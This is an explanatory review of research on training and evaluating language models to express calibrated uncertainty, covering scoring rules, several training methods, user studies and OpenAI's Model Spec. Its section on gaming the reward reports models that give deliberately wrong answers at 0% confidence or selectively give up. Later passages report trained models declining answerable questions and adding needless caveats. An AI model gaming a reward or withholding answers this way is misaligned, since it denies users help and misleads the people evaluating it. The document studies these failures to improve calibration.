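q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Under squared-error loss, a model's stated confidence p affects its expected loss only through (p − q)², where q is the probability that its answer is correct. The expected loss is therefore lowest when p equals q. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. If q is 0.6, the expected loss is 0.24 for stating 60%, 0.36 for 95% and 0.40 for 100%.

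Some reasonable-looking scores don't reward accurate confidence. Suppose the loss were the distance between the stated confidence, p, and the outcome, which is 1 − p for a right answer and p for a wrong one. If an answer had a 60% chance of being right, the expected loss would be 0.6 − 0.2p, which is lowest when p is 100%. A model trained on this score would learn to state certainty in answers that are right only 60% of the time.

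Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward for correctness alone. This reward encourages guessing, and it doesn't depend on stated confidence, so a model can say 100% every time without penalty. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that such training will produce an overconfident model.

### Rewarding accuracy and calibration together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined the two scores. Their reward is

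c − (p − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99, while a wrong one with the same confidence loses 0.81. If the model states its true chance q, its expected reward is q − q(1 − q), or q². This increases with q, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and then stating how likely that is.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on 20,000 questions that required facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from some questions, so the model had to recognise when it lacked information. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence score. The researchers also tested it on six other datasets, including trivia, maths and graduate-level science.

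| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

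Training a model only for correctness gave the same results as if it had rated every answer at 100% confidence. On the training task, calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model got more answers right, so its high confidence was more often justified. Damani and colleagues write that ordinary training hurts calibration, which was true only on the other datasets.

Most of the benefit came from the reward rather than the written analysis. When the researchers told the model trained with the combined reward to skip the analysis, its calibration error rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, and its output was less than half as long. Adding the analysis to the model trained with the correctness-only reward reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

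When the model answered a question several times, weighting each vote by its stated confidence produced better final answers than a simple majority. But on unfamiliar datasets, its confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%. These tests measured the confidence scores and involved no human readers.

*RL-ARC* (2026) extends this approach by basing the reward on the confidence a model states during its reasoning as well as on its final confidence.

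### Can a model game the reward?

A model trained only on the Brier score can avoid any loss by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. An attempt with a 60% chance of being right, reported at 60% confidence, has an expected loss of 0.24, so it scores worse than the wrong answer.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. They trained a smaller Qwen model with several rewards on questions similar to those in the Damani study. The second column of the table below gives the expected reward when the model states 30% confidence in an answer that has a 30% chance of being right. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns zero under every reward in the table.

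| Reward | Expected reward for a 30% answer | Accuracy, easy questions | Accuracy, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.30 | 63% | 21% |
| Brier score only | −0.21 | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 0.09 | 63% | 20% |
| Correctness and twice the Brier score | −0.12 | 53% | 10% |

When the weight of the Brier score is doubled, an honest attempt with less than a 50% chance of being right scores lower than giving up. Accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, which suggests that the model was giving up selectively. Some models in the study replied "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which is honest but withholds an answer that might have helped the user.

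The same reward had little effect on one set of maths problems but reduced accuracy to almost zero on another, so a developer who tested on only the first set could miss the problem.

Tan and colleagues show how to build safe rewards from the penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed for wrong answers. The method can be pictured as a series of exams, each with its own confidence threshold. A model that states 60% confidence in an answer is treated as giving that answer on every exam with a threshold below 60% and leaving the question blank on the rest. Its reward is a weighted average of its scores on these exams. If an exam with threshold t has a weight of 2(1 − t), this average equals the combined reward that Damani and colleagues used.

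A safe reward removes the incentive to give up, but training with one can still reduce accuracy. One of the rewards that Tan and colleagues prove safe penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence. It cut accuracy on the easier questions in a set of difficult maths problems from 53% to 33%. The researchers say that accuracy under the safe rewards was largely similar to accuracy under correctness-only training, which is true of most of their results but not this one.

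### Learning from examples

Developers can fine-tune a model on examples of well-worded answers instead of rewarding its attempts. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) describes two early versions. Mielke and co-authors (2022) trained a separate program to predict whether an answer was right, then used its prediction to control which hedge the chatbot wrote. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 itself to add a statement such as "high confidence". According to Damani and colleagues, the target for that statement was the model's measured accuracy.

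ConfTuner (Li and co-authors, 2025) uses the Brier score in fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues describe its objective as a version of the Brier loss for a fixed set of confidence levels. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of writing "60%" and a 30% chance of writing "90%" after a wrong answer. The average loss is 0.7 × 0.6² + 0.3 × 0.9², or about 0.50. Training would reduce this loss by making lower percentages more likely after similar answers. Developers need to know only whether each answer is right, because the loss leads the model towards the right percentage. Tan and colleagues note that ConfTuner treats accuracy as secondary.

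Eikema and colleagues aimed for internal confidence instead, so they didn't need correct answers at all. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, has four steps:

1. Ask the model each question ten times.
2. For each reply, count how many of the others don't contradict it.
3. Convert that share into a phrase, using a scale based on the research that Vogel and colleagues pooled. For example, 60% becomes "likely" and 85% becomes "very likely".
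4. Add the phrase to the reply and fine-tune the model on the result.

In one study, researchers tested three open models on 5,654 questions, many about obscure subjects. Faithfulness scores rose from 0.52–0.53 to 0.71–0.79 when a second model worked confidence phrases naturally into the training sentences. Scores reached only 0.59–0.73 when the phrase was added as a separate sentence, such as "It is likely". A model can score about 0.75 just by hedging every answer equally, but these models used phrases ranging from "impossible" to "certain".

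The phrases make some answers very odd. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, one model replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." Elsley was the model's answer, but the sentence reads like an argument against him. On the obscure questions, 73% of this model's answers used a phrase between "impossible" and "somewhat doubtful". "I don't know, but it might be Bryan Elsley" would express a similar level of doubt and be much easier to understand. The faithfulness score doesn't penalise the odd wording because it measures only the level of confidence.

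The method also can't correct a mistake that the model makes in all ten replies, because the training example will present that answer as certain. GPT-5 rated how decisive the answers sounded, and its ratings agreed closely with the researchers' labels on 100 examples. The study didn't test whether the wording helped readers.

### Training for the reader's belief

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to write paragraphs that help readers make accurate predictions. They call a model linguistically calibrated if readers of its text can give calibrated answers to related questions.

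First, the researchers sampled many paragraphs on each topic and had another model combine them into one. If 90% of the samples named one band as the answer to a music question and 5% named another, the combined paragraph would mention both with those levels of confidence. They then fine-tuned Llama on these combined paragraphs, which taught it to express its internal confidence.

In the second stage, Llama wrote a paragraph without seeing the specific question that a reader would later answer. A simulated reader listed the possible answers in the paragraph and assigned each a probability. Llama's reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer. A probability of 0.9 scores −0.11, while 0.05 scores −3.0, so the penalty is large when the paragraph leaves the reader confident in a wrong answer.

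Tan and colleagues found that a logarithmic reward on its own destroyed accuracy. The model chose which answer to state its confidence in, so it could score well by giving a false answer with 0% confidence. This gains nothing under Band and colleagues' reward, which depends on the probability a simulated reader gives the correct answer. The model could still exploit this reward by writing a paragraph that led the simulated reader to give several answers 90% each. Band and colleagues therefore added a penalty when the probabilities didn't add up to 100%, and another for moving too far from the fine-tuned model's writing.

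They tested the result with people and simulated readers, and told both to ignore what they already knew. On trivia, both were better calibrated than when they read text from models trained only to be factual, and their accuracy was similar or better. This is good evidence that a simulated reader can be useful in training, but the tests on other subjects used only simulated readers.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, also trained models with a simulated listener, but asked it only to accept or reject short answers. They collected ten replies to each of 10,000 trivia questions and removed the answer itself from each reply, so that the listener had to judge the wording. They then trained the models to prefer replies that led the listener to accept a right answer or reject a wrong one. Rejecting a right answer ranked lower, and accepting a wrong one ranked lowest.

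Five people then judged answers that Mistral-7B gave before and after this training. The researchers left out questions whose answers the judges already knew. The last row is the totals minus the other counts, and probably includes replies such as "I don't know".

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right answers rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 | 17 |
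| Other replies rejected | 10 | 24 |
| **Total** | **79** | **78** |

People accepted about half as many wrong answers and almost as many right ones, which is what hedging should do. The difference in wrong answers accepted was statistically significant, but five judges and fewer than 80 answers per version are too few to estimate the benefit precisely.

Because the listener judged tone, the model also learned to sound more authoritative when it was likely to be right. For example, it said with 100% confidence that the attack on Pearl Harbor was in December, and gave the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." It also added more details to its answers. These could mislead people when the model is confident but wrong, since even false details can impress those who don't know the subject.

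### Rewriting the answer afterwards

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) leaves the original model unchanged and edits its answers. The most successful version samples 20 answers to a question, measures how many share the most common meaning, and corrects that share with a formula fitted to questions with known answers. If 18 of the 20 answers give the year 1893, the uncorrected confidence is 90%. If answers with that much agreement have usually been right about 70% of the time, the formula lowers the confidence to about 70%.

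The system then looks up five expressions that convey roughly this level of confidence, and a second model uses them to rewrite the answer. Looking up expressions kept the wording closer to the corrected confidence than giving the second model the numbers and letting it choose its own hedges.

Yeh and colleagues report large improvements in "faithfulness", but they use the word differently from Eikema and colleagues. They measure how much a reader's belief would have to change on learning whether the answer was right, so their measure concerns accuracy rather than the model's internal confidence.

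The readers in these tests were three language models, whose judgments the researchers had compared with human ratings from another study. Using models let the researchers test many answers, but it doesn't show whether people would make better decisions. Sampling 20 answers to every question would also be expensive for a popular assistant.

### New subjects and lost answers

A model that learns to state its confidence accurately in one subject can still misstate it in another. The table compares results on the training dataset with results on other data. The rows use different measures, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

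| Study and measure | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, calibration error | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Eikema and colleagues, faithfulness score | 0.78 | 0.76–0.77 |
| Yeh and colleagues, reduction in calibration error | 45–59% | 30–62% |

A calibration error of 0.21 is large, the same as that of a model that always states 77% confidence but is right 56% of the time. Faithfulness may carry over more easily than calibration because it depends only on how consistently a model answers, while the relationship between consistency and accuracy can change with the subject. But Eikema and colleagues' other datasets also consisted of short factual questions, so theirs was an easier test.

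Yeh and colleagues sometimes got better results when they corrected models' confidence with a formula from another dataset than with one from the same dataset. They found that this happened when the models' confidence was off in the same direction on both datasets, but more strongly on the one the formula came from. A correction that mainly lowers confidence can help on many datasets where models are overconfident, but would do harm where they are underconfident.

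Band and colleagues also tested their model on a task further from its training, writing biographies. Its claims were better calibrated than those of models trained only for factuality, and more of them were true. The researchers attribute at least some of the gain in accuracy to less precise claims, which are easier to get right but less informative. In a biography of the racing car designer Rory Byrne, the model labelled only one claim "certain", that he had a profound impact on Formula One cars. It gave 75% confidence to a more specific claim about the teams he had worked for.

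Training can also reduce the number of useful answers. After LACIE training, the base version of Mistral-7B declined to answer 25% of trivia questions, up from less than 1%, even though every training example contained an answer. It mostly declined questions that the original model was likely to get wrong. But in one case its response was a request for more information about a Diana Ross album, when the original model had correctly named a hit single from it. On a test of common misconceptions, its truthfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.55, while its informativeness score fell from 0.99 to 0.90.

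Eikema and colleagues' method reduced accuracy less, by up to 3.6 percentage points compared with an ordinary prompt. They scored accuracy generously, counting a reply as correct even if it called the right answer "impossible".

Damani and colleagues found a clearer trade-off between calibration and accuracy when they trained a model on maths. Fine-tuning the model on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis before the maths training reduced its calibration error on other subjects from 0.25 to 0.18. But its accuracy on those subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, possibly because the fine-tuning made it lose some of what it had learned.

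### What developers disclose

A developer's description of its training may not make clear what behaviour it rewarded. *Narrow Decision Models* reports that TypeSafe trained its model Jev with what the company calls "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions", but TypeSafe hasn't made the details public. The name suggests that Jev was rewarded when its confidence matched its accuracy, but readers can't tell from it how wrong answers affected the reward or which questions TypeSafe used in training.

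An open reimplementation of TypeSafe's Jev shows one way to train a model to state its confidence accurately. The program picks an option at random according to the model's own probabilities. If the option had probability p, the reward is 1 − p when it is right and −p when it is wrong. For an option with a probability of 90%, the reward is 0.1 if it is right and −0.9 if it is wrong. On average, this pushes the model toward a better Brier score. People outside TypeSafe can't confirm from the public description that Jev uses the same reward.

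Developers can also publish calibration results without describing any training for calibration. Band and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 finding that training on human preferences tended to make models poorly calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Outsiders can run similar tests by asking a model questions with known answers. But unless they know what the model was trained on, they can't tell whether a good result would hold on unfamiliar questions. The calibration error of 0.03 in Damani and colleagues' study, for example, was measured on questions like those used in training.

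## How should an assistant state uncertainty and stay useful?

An assistant should mention its doubt when that could change what the user does, and should say which claim it doubts. It can also make checking easier by explaining why it is unsure and how to settle the question. Experiments support parts of this advice, but also show that features meant to help users can make them less careful with the rest of an answer.

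### When is doubt worth mentioning?

The earlier example of a $2 check follows a general rule. If checking always finds the error, it is worthwhile when

(1 − p)L > c,

where p is the chance that the answer is right, L is the cost of an undetected error and c is the cost of checking. This means that p must be below 1 − c/L. If an error costs $100 and checking costs $5, the user should check any answer that is less than 95% likely to be right. The table shows what a user gains from learning the true probability in that case.

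| True chance of being right | What the user assumes | Expected cost if not told | Expected cost if told | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 97% | $30 (accepts) | $5 (checks) | $25 |
| 70% | 90% | $5 (checks) | $5 (checks) | $0 |
| 96% | 99% | $4 (accepts) | $4 (accepts) | $0 |
| 99% | 90% | $5 (checks) | $1 (accepts) | $4 |

Stating uncertainty helps only if it lowers the user's confidence below the 95% threshold. Stating well-founded confidence can also help, by saving the user an unnecessary check. For a trivial question, where an error costs $1 and checking still costs $5, checking isn't worthwhile however doubtful the answer is. Adding "probably" does little harm there, but a paragraph of caveats wastes the user's time.

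Checking can miss errors. If it finds them with probability d, the left side of the rule becomes d(1 − p)L. In the $100 example, a check that finds half of all errors is worth less, so the threshold falls from 95% to 90%.

An assistant can also reduce the cost of checking by naming the page that would settle the question. If this cuts the cost from $5 to $1, it becomes worthwhile to check any answer that is less than 99% likely to be correct. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that people weigh the benefit of checking against the effort, and that they are less likely to rely too much on AI when checking is more worthwhile.

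### Words or numbers, before or after

Words are too imprecise to show whether a probability is above a threshold as high as 95%. Respondents to Kucharski's quiz put "highly likely" at 85% on average, and a reader can't tell from the phrase whether an assistant means 93% or 97%. Adding a number would help, but only if the assistant has a good basis for it. Otherwise, "probably" is more honest than an invented number.

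Kim et al. and Steyvers et al. put their hedges at the start of the answer, so their experiments don't show whether a hedge would work as well at the end. Readers see a warning at the start before they have accepted the claim, but they may not read one at the end. In a long answer, though, an opening "I'm not sure" casts doubt on every claim equally. Putting the hedge in the same sentence as the doubtful claim avoids both problems, and makes the hedge more likely to stay with the claim when someone copies the sentence into an email.

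### Finding the doubtful parts of a long answer

A long answer may contain dozens of claims, and users can't check them all. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how people cope with this by having 12 people read AI-written biographies and explanations and mark anything that seemed doubtful. The participants marked single words, whole passages and contradictions between sentences. One contradictory answer said that something had been observed in 1054 but first detected in 1968.

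Exact dates and names often made these readers suspicious, but people in Bower and colleagues' experiment took specific details as a sign that a human writer was knowledgeable. Some of Mei and colleagues' participants said they expected AI to invent precise details, which may explain the difference.

The researchers then built a system called U-Lens, which marks doubtful passages in an answer and lists them in order of priority. It uses signals such as the probabilities of a claim's words to estimate the probability that the claim is factually supported, with a formula fitted to 120 other answers. The priority is 1 minus that probability, so the claims least likely to be supported come first. When the user selects a passage, U-Lens suggests what might be wrong with it and how to check.

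Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 tested the system. Each checked one AI-written text with U-Lens and another with a simpler display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. Both displays used the same formula. Participants could make only five checks per text, and then had to write notes for a teammate who would use that text.

| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
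| Passages inspected that contained an error | 50% | 92% |
| Checks spent on text without an error (out of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Checked claims judged correctly | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the notes (0 to 5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |

U-Lens was clearly better at helping people find errors. Its advantage in judging the claims could be due to chance. Several of these averages are possible with 16 participants but not with 18, so the analysis seems to have left out two people.

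Almost all the items that people checked with U-Lens contained an error, but people misjudged more than a quarter of them. If checking finds about 72.5% of errors, the threshold in the $100 example falls from 95% to about 93%.

The test can't show which part of U-Lens helped, because U-Lens differed from the labels in several ways. It marked smaller passages, ranked them, gave reasons and suggested actions. The texts also came from a small model, and the researchers left out any that were nearly free of errors. With a more accurate model, the same ranking would lead people to check more claims that were already correct.

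Six participants worried that jumping between the passages U-Lens marked gave them a fragmented view of the text. One said there was "no way" they would check an unmarked sentence. An interface that marks doubtful claims should therefore show what it has and hasn't examined.

### Highlighting individual words

U-Lens turns word probabilities into an estimate of whether a claim is supported. Villavicencio and colleagues tested word shading that shows the probabilities more directly. If a model writes "1893" as two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, their geometric mean is 0.6, so the display gives the word an uncertainty of 40%. Users could hover over the word to see this figure, and could hide the shading on words below a threshold they chose.

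A low-probability word doesn't necessarily mean that a fact is doubtful. A model might give one date a very high probability but split the probability of the verb between "opened" and "was inaugurated". A display that shades low-probability words would then shade the verb.

Villavicencio and colleagues also asked participants to rate their confidence in their own final answers from 1 to 5. The average was 4.25 without any uncertainty information and 4.16 with shaded words. It was significantly lower with a single percentage for the whole answer (4.09) and with the diagram of separate arguments (3.96). About a third of the final answers were wrong, so some loss of confidence may have been warranted, but it didn't lead to better decisions.

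The evidence on confidence in the AI itself is unclear. In the main analysis, confidence did not differ significantly between the displays and was lowest on average for the diagram, but in an exploratory analysis of the same experiment, it was highest for the diagram. Participants' comments about the shading were also mixed, though some said it showed them where to check.

### Giving a reason and a next step

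"I'm not sure" doesn't tell a user what to do next. A reason often does, because different kinds of doubt call for different actions.

| Reason for doubt | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The assistant can't recall who designed a bridge | Look it up |
| Old information | The canal's timetable may have changed | Check the operator's website |
| Ambiguous question | "Opened" could mean 1893 or the reopening in 1948 | Answer both, or ask |
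| Nobody can know | What an engineer privately thought of the plan | Stop searching |
| Future event | A landslide may close the canal next year | Give a probability and plan for both outcomes |

Seventeen of the 18 people who tested U-Lens said its explanations helped them see what was in question. One described the problem with the simpler labels: "You say this sentence is low-confidence, but what exactly are you questioning?" But eight found the explanations too long or repetitive. The explanations were also guesses about what could be wrong with the text, so they didn't necessarily give the real reason for the model's low score.

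Suggesting a next step seems to make checking faster. People who chose to check a claim on Wikipedia took an average of 178 seconds with U-Lens and 247 with the sentence labels. They followed U-Lens's main recommendation in only 43 of 90 checks, but ten people said it helped them decide what to ask or look for. Some people found the advice useful even though they chose another way to check.

If an assistant finds two or three answers plausible, it can name them all. This helps most when the user can act without knowing which is right. Someone told that a museum closes at either 5 or 6 can arrive at 3. A list of ten possible dates would be less useful than one date clearly labeled as a guess.

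### Two answers rewritten

The answers below are invented. One user asks how long hard-boiled eggs keep in the fridge, and another asks whether the Corinth Canal will be open for a sailing trip next month.

| | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Over-hedged | I'm not a food-safety expert, and storage times may vary. It is generally thought that hard-boiled eggs might keep for around a week, though this doesn't guarantee that any particular egg is safe. | Hard-boiled eggs keep for a week in the fridge. Throw away any that have been out of it for more than two hours. |
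| Overconfident | Yes, the canal will be open, so you can book your crossing. | Probably, but check with the canal's operator before you book. My timetable is from last year, and landslides have closed the canal before. If it is shut, you will have to sail around the Peloponnese. |

The revised egg answer drops the disclaimer and the reply to an objection nobody raised, and adds a warning about something the user can act on. The revised canal answer gives two reasons for doubt, a quick way to resolve it, and what happens if the answer is wrong. It doesn't give a percentage, because an old timetable is a poor basis for choosing between 75% and 85%.

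### When the assistant asks a question first

An assistant can remove some uncertainty by asking what the user means before it answers. Zheng and colleagues tested how this affects how careful people are afterwards. Their 180 participants each faced three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Half got a plan immediately. The others first answered two questions about their preferences and got a plan based on their answers.

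Each participant saw one plan that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one. In the smart-lock task, the lock had to be installed within a week. A faulty plan might recommend a lock that users could install themselves, as they wanted, but that took two weeks to arrive. Participants could spot the mistake by comparing the plan with the list of requirements on the screen.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
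|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty plans where the user named the mistake | 38% | 30% |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied, and saw less need to double-check. They accepted more plans, both correct and faulty. The difference in how often they named the mistake could be due to chance. Their general trust in the assistant did not differ significantly, so a survey about trust could have missed the change.

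The effect was strongest for the topics the assistant had asked about. People accepted 60% of the plans with a mistake in one of those topics, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. They named the mistake in 23% of cases when it was in one of those topics and 37% when it was elsewhere. Once people had decided their preference about installing the lock, they may have felt that installation as a whole was settled.

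Acceptance rose partly because the plans suited people better. Without questions, the plans followed randomly chosen preferences, so people had good reasons to reject even some plans that met every requirement. The experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of being asked.

Two-thirds of the plans were faulty, far more than users would tolerate from a real assistant. If 90 of 100 plans were correct and the acceptance rates stayed the same, with the questions people would accept about 68 correct plans instead of 55, and about 5 faulty ones instead of 4. That would usually be worthwhile unless mistakes had very serious consequences.

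An assistant could reduce the harm by checking its plan against the user's requirements, especially on topics it has asked about, and telling the user the result. For example, "You can install this lock yourself, but it arrives in two weeks, after your deadline" would make the conflict clear.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

Developers can write such choices into the documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 version) tells the assistant to communicate uncertainty "whenever doing so would (or should) influence the user's behavior", and to consider how unsure it is and how much harm a wrong answer could do. This is close to the checking rule but doesn't mention the effort of checking.

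The document also ranks five outcomes from best to worst: "confident right answer", "hedged right answer", "no answer", "hedged wrong answer", and "confident wrong answer". OpenAI adds that the ranking doesn't mean the assistant should avoid expressing uncertainty.

The ranking alone doesn't determine what a model should do at a given level of confidence, because that also depends on how much better each outcome is than the next. Both sets of invented values below follow OpenAI's order.

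| | Values A | Values B |
|---|---|---|
| Confident right answer | 1 | 1 |
| Hedged right answer | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged wrong answer | −1 | −0.2 |
| Confident wrong answer | −3 | −3 |
| **Best to give no answer** | below 56% | below 20% |
| **Best to hedge** | 56–91% | 20–93% |
| **Best to answer plainly** | above 91% | above 93% |

A model that is 40% sure of a date should not guess under the first set of values, which suits a user who may act on a guess without checking it. It should offer a hedged guess under the second set, which suits a user who can easily check.

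According to the document, an assistant that receives an unclear request should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking a question. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should answer for Rochester, New York, and mention that there are other cities named Rochester. If a user asks what a pill is for and the photograph is too blurry to read, the assistant should ask for the name of the medicine instead of guessing.

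The rules also allow some false expressions of doubt. In one example that OpenAI approves of, a developer has told a chatbot to hide which model it runs on, and when a user asks, the chatbot replies, "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." OpenAI also tells the assistant to answer as if it didn't know when a straight answer would reveal certain protected information. OpenAI expects such cases to be rare, but they mean that "I'm not sure" doesn't always reflect the model's uncertainty.

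OpenAI has since revised the document, so the 2025 ranking may no longer be current. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists another update on October 29, 2026, which adjusted the default behaviour and removed most of the detailed style guidance.

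### Do the models follow the rules?

OpenAI's tests suggest that its models mostly follow the Model Spec as a whole. For *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) wrote 596 prompts with the help of AI models and had GPT-5 Thinking grade the responses. GPT-4o followed the rules in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. GPT-5 Thinking was both the grader and the highest scorer, so it may have favoured answers like its own.

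These rates cover everything in the document, from tone to dangerous requests, so they don't show how well the models express uncertainty. The test also graded only one response to each prompt, which can show whether the model hedged but not whether it would give the same answer again. Testing whether the hedge was faithful would require repeated samples.

Between revisions of the document, OpenAI also adjusts how its models hedge. In March 2026, it announced that GPT-5.3 Instant would use fewer unnecessary caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing". The change was a response to user feedback, and the announcement includes no measurements. Liao and colleagues later found that newer GPT models added more needless qualifications to scientific writing, but they didn't test GPT-5.3 Instant.

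### Should wording depend on the reader?

An assistant that is 60% sure could say "75%" to a user who always subtracts 15 points. The argument for doing so is that the user's decision depends on their belief, not on the assistant's wording.

The strongest objection to inflating a stated confidence to offset readers' discounting is that the assistant has to guess how each reader will interpret the number. Suppose it is 60% confident, and half of its users subtract 15 points while the other half take numbers literally. Saying "75%" to everyone would mislead the users who take it literally, just as saying "60%" would mislead those who subtract. A user may also forward the answer to someone else, or learn from experience that "75%" means 60% and start subtracting even more. Finally, the inflated number would be false, which is a problem for an assistant that is supposed to be honest about its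 confidence.

There is a much better case for adapting words to the reader than for adapting numbers, because words don't have a fixed numerical meaning. It makes sense for an assistant that is 60% sure to choose a phrase its readers will take to mean about 60%. Rathi and colleagues found that people relied more on hedged answers in Japanese than in English, so a direct translation of an English hedge could convey too much confidence. In that case, a different Japanese phrase would be a better translation.

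Assistants could also give everyone the same confidence number but adapt the wording and explanation to the reader. U-Lens adapts its explanations in a similar way. Users say how familiar they are with a topic, and beginners then get more background while experts get more detail about the evidence. Mei and colleagues instructed the model that rewrites these explanations not to change the doubtful passage, the evidence for its priority or the recommended action.

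### Who is unsure when an assistant says "I'm not sure"?

When a person says "I'm not sure", listeners assume the speaker has searched their memory and felt doubt. A language model may have no such experience. Critics of first-person wording worry that it encourages people to see a mind in the system, and perhaps to trust it as they would a candid friend. It could also lead people to think the model has examined its own uncertainty, even though its hedges only loosely match its internal confidence.

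Impersonal wording can misstate who is uncertain. "It is not clear when the Corinth Canal opened" suggests that historians disagree, but the date is well known and only the assistant is unsure. A user who believed it might not look the date up. "I'm not sure when it opened" correctly attributes the doubt to the assistant. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, first-person hedges also had a clearer effect on users' decisions than impersonal ones.

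A model's statement that it is uncertain can be accurate even if the model has no mind. Yona, Geva and Matias propose that such a statement should mean only that the model's answers are inconsistent. With that definition, people can agree on whether the statement is true even if they disagree about machine consciousness. It is false if the model adds it to an answer that it would give every time.

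An assistant can often avoid the dispute by describing the problem itself. OpenAI gives "I can't quite make out the label" as a good reply to the blurry photograph. Similar replies, such as "I found no source for this date" and "my information ends last year", are in the first person but describe what the system has or lacks. They tell the user more than "I'm not sure" does. When the only evidence of doubt is that repeated answers differ, "I get different answers when I try this again" would be more exact, provided the system has actually tried.
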